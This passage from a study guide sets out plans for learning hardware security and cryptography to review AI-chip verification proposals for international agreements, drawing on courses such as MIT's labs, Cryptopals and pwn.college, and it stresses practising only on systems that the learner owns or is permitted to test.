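| Five chapters of Anderson | 6 to read, 20 with threat models | None | Free, or $44 for the e-book | Anderson's account of what went wrong | High |
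| Cryptography chapters, Cryptopals and an attestation program | 40 | Simple Python | One book | The attack works or fails | High for signed reports |
| Power analysis | 20 | Simple Python | Free, or $60 for a Nano | The key appears or doesn't | Medium |
| MIT's course | 168 | Computer architecture, C | Free, apart from machines | None for outsiders | Medium, as most attacks run through software |
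| pwn.college's advanced course | 300–450 | Programming | Free | Flags, public chat | Low |
| AI Security Forum's bootcamp | About 80 for ten days | Some comfort with coding | Free | Teaching assistants | Medium, with a day on attestation |
| *AI Security Bootcamp Singapore* | 7 days | 5 years in security | Free, apart from travel | Speakers and exercises | Medium, with a session on treaty violations |
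| BlueDot Impact's course | 40 | No technical background | Free | Live discussion | Low |
| One claim review | 3–6 | None | Free | Published criticism or a specialist | It is the task itself |

Money is seldom the obstacle, but the eight-week summer bootcamp described in the University of Warwick's *AI Security & Safety* (2026) costs £3,000. Scholarships are available.

Hardware can be an obstacle in MIT's labs, because MIT says it can't give people studying alone access to its machines. Four of the eight labs run on an ordinary laptop: the C crash course, website fingerprinting, CPU fuzzing and CPU verification. Together they carry 40% of the lab marks, according to MIT's *Labs*. The Spectre and ASLR labs need system software that MIT doesn't currently provide. For Rowhammer, MIT suggests buying a refurbished Dell Optiplex 7010, which is what its own team uses.

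The three plans below are proposals, and nobody has compared them in a trial. A learner who already knows part of the material can skip that part.

### About 40 hours, for someone who writes policy

This plan needs no programming. Its aim is to prepare someone to question experts, not to replace them.

| Step | Hours | Reason for its place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review one mechanism from O'Gara and colleagues, such as reports on how many chips a developer has linked, before reading their list of attacks | 4 | Records what the learner could do before studying |
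| Anderson's chapters on metering, nuclear weapons and seals, writing a threat model for each main case first | 10 | Directs attention to operators and inspectors before ciphers |
| Wong's chapters on signatures and hardware | 8 | Explains what a signed report guarantees |
| Anderson's chapter on tamper resistance | 4 | Shows how an owner might get the key that the signature depends on |
| Compare two surveys that seem to disagree | 10 | Uses everything so far |
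| Talk to a specialist, then redo the first review | 4 | The learner now has specific questions to ask |

Scher and Thiergart are a good choice for the comparison. They conclude that verifying many international agreements on AI is probably feasible, even if it is needed very soon, given substantial political will and some participation from the monitored countries. Baker and colleagues are much less confident in today's technical methods. The learner should work out whether the two surveys differ in their assessment of the technology or in how much access they assume inspectors will have.

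To decide whether to stop studying, the learner spends an hour on each of two unfamiliar proposals, writing down the prover, the verifier, the threat model and three questions. The learner can stop if a specialist says that, for each proposal, the answers to at least two of the three questions could change the verdict. Otherwise, reviewing more claims will probably help more than reading another book.

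### 150 to 200 hours, for someone who reviews technical proposals

A reviewer needs to estimate the resources an attack requires, so this plan adds practical work. Anyone who can't yet write simple Python should learn that first.

| Step | Hours | Reason for its place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 40-hour plan | 40 | Gives the later exercises a purpose |
| Definitions of security in Katz and Lindell, then a short attestation program with one check removed at a time | 25 | Shows what each check prevents |
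| Cryptopals challenges on altered messages, homemade signatures and reused random numbers | 15 | Breaks designs that look reasonable on paper |
| Power analysis with recorded traces, then the random-delay exercise on a Nano | 20 | Removes the assumption that the key stays secret |
| MIT's website fingerprinting lab and three of its lectures | 18 | Teaches the learner to ask why a measurement works |
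| Ten claim reviews | 50 | Applies all of this to the actual task |

The three lectures in MIT's *Lecture Readings* are on physical attacks, trusted execution environments and hardware security modules, which are protected devices for storing keys. The lab time is a guess based on its marks. MIT students spend about 126 hours on the course outside class, and this lab is worth 10% of the lab marks, so it should take them about 13 hours.

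The plan adds up to 168 hours, the same as MIT's whole course. Someone who spent that time on the course would learn far more about processors than the plan teaches, but wouldn't review any verification claims.

Reviewers don't need to be able to build what they review. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes a kind of expertise that people develop by talking with specialists, without full immersion in the practical work, and says that peer review and review committees depend on it. Reading can't replace these conversations, so at least a few of the ten reviews should end in a discussion with an engineer.

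The learner should do one review after the cryptography and another after the power analysis, to find out early whether the exercises are helping. The last eight reviews also serve as the test for when to stop. A specialist writes down the most important assumption in each proposal beforehand, and the learner passes by finding it in at least seven of the eight. Someone who finds it only half the time would pass by luck 3.5% of the time, while someone who finds it 90% of the time would pass 81% of the time. If the test were shortened to five reviews with a pass mark of four, the weaker reviewer would pass 19% of the time.

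### 400 hours or more, for someone who builds prototypes

The 80,000 Hours objection is most convincing for policy researchers with no engineering background, who should probably join an engineer's project instead. The plan makes more sense for people who already work in software, machine learning or computing hardware, since Baker and colleagues expect those skills to be very applicable too.

| Step | Hours | Reason for its place |
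| --- | --- | --- |
| The reviewer's plan without its ten reviews | 118 | Builders should know how similar devices have failed |
| pwn.college's modules on Linux, computer architecture and network security | 60 | Gives practice with the low-level tools that a prototype needs |
| MIT's C crash course and its labs on CPU fuzzing and CPU verification | 40 | Searches for flaws in somebody else's design |
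| A written threat model, then a prototype of one mechanism | 140 | The builder can't quietly change the threat model to suit the finished device |
| An attack by an outsider, then repairs | 60 | Finds what the builder overlooked |

The CPU verification lab is about checking a chip's design, not about catching a prover who cheats.

For people early in their careers, 80,000 Hours recommends quickly developing expertise in one subfield, such as one method of hardware verification. One possible project is a small network tap. In the approach Cankaya describes, the prover declares what its chips are doing, and the verifier checks this using devices added to the data centre and a separate, closely guarded computer cluster. Workshop participants thought that small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts could still be fairly representative of what a treaty needs. Programmable network cards are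 easier to experiment with than chips with reconfigurable circuits, but have weaker security properties. A beginner could use a network card and record in the threat model what it fails to protect against.

The order of the last two steps follows Baker and colleagues, who suggest pilot programmes, then attacks by world-class experts, and only then manufacturing. The outsider who attacks the learner's prototype should get the full design and about 20 hours. If the threat model already included the outsider's best attack and estimated its cost to within a factor of ten, the learner can stop studying and work on a real system. An earlier decision point comes at 218 hours, just before the prototype, when a learner who couldn't finish the MIT labs should instead work as a reviewer alongside an engineer.

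A ten-week fellowship such as MATS takes about as long as this plan and comes with a mentor, so it is usually the better choice for anyone who can get a place.

### Feedback for people who study alone

A reading group of three or four people is free and works best if everyone writes their notes before the meeting. Otherwise, beginners can easily follow the most confident member, as the followers in Goldman's example believe whatever their guru says. One member can play the prover and try to cheat the scheme while the others defend it.

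Specialists in AI verification are too scarce to review every learner's work in full, so a learner should send them one page and a specific question. Security engineers outside that specialty can also check much of a claim review, because the weak assumption is often about keys, maintenance or physical access. If 80,000 Hours is right that AI knowledge is easier to pick up than security knowledge, an hour's explanation of the proposal may be enough to prepare them.

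Open course communities are better for practical problems. In the podcast episode pwn.college (2025), the site's founders discuss the importance of its Discord community. Members can help with a challenge, but few are likely to have read a treaty proposal.

*Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026) reports on 309 students who could use an AI tutor during a 15-week security course on pwn.college. The tutor could see a student's terminal but not the solution, and it was instructed to guide students with questions. Students asked directly for a solution in only 3.5% of their 142,526 queries.

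In all nine modules, students who tended to open conversations with the AI tutor by asking a specific question completed at least as many challenges as confused students who kept submitting code and errors. The gap grew from under 1% on the introductory material to 14.3% on the most advanced. Stronger students may ask more specific questions, so this doesn't prove that the questions helped. Students also found the tutor less useful as the material got harder, though it ran on GPT-4o, now an old model.

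A learner can still copy the habit for free by telling the tutor what they tried, what they expected and what happened instead. When reviewing a claim, they should finish their own notes before asking the tutor for its best objection.

### Permission

Learners should practise only on systems that they own or have permission to test. MIT warns its students that attacking other people's computers without permission may be illegal. A rented cloud server belongs to the cloud company, and an attack on its memory or cache could affect other customers, so learners should do labs on those attacks on their own machines. Testing an employer's GPU requires the employer's permission, preferably in writing. A CTF site permits attacks on its challenges, but not on the website that hosts them. Anyone who gives an AI agent hacking tools should block its access to every system except the target.
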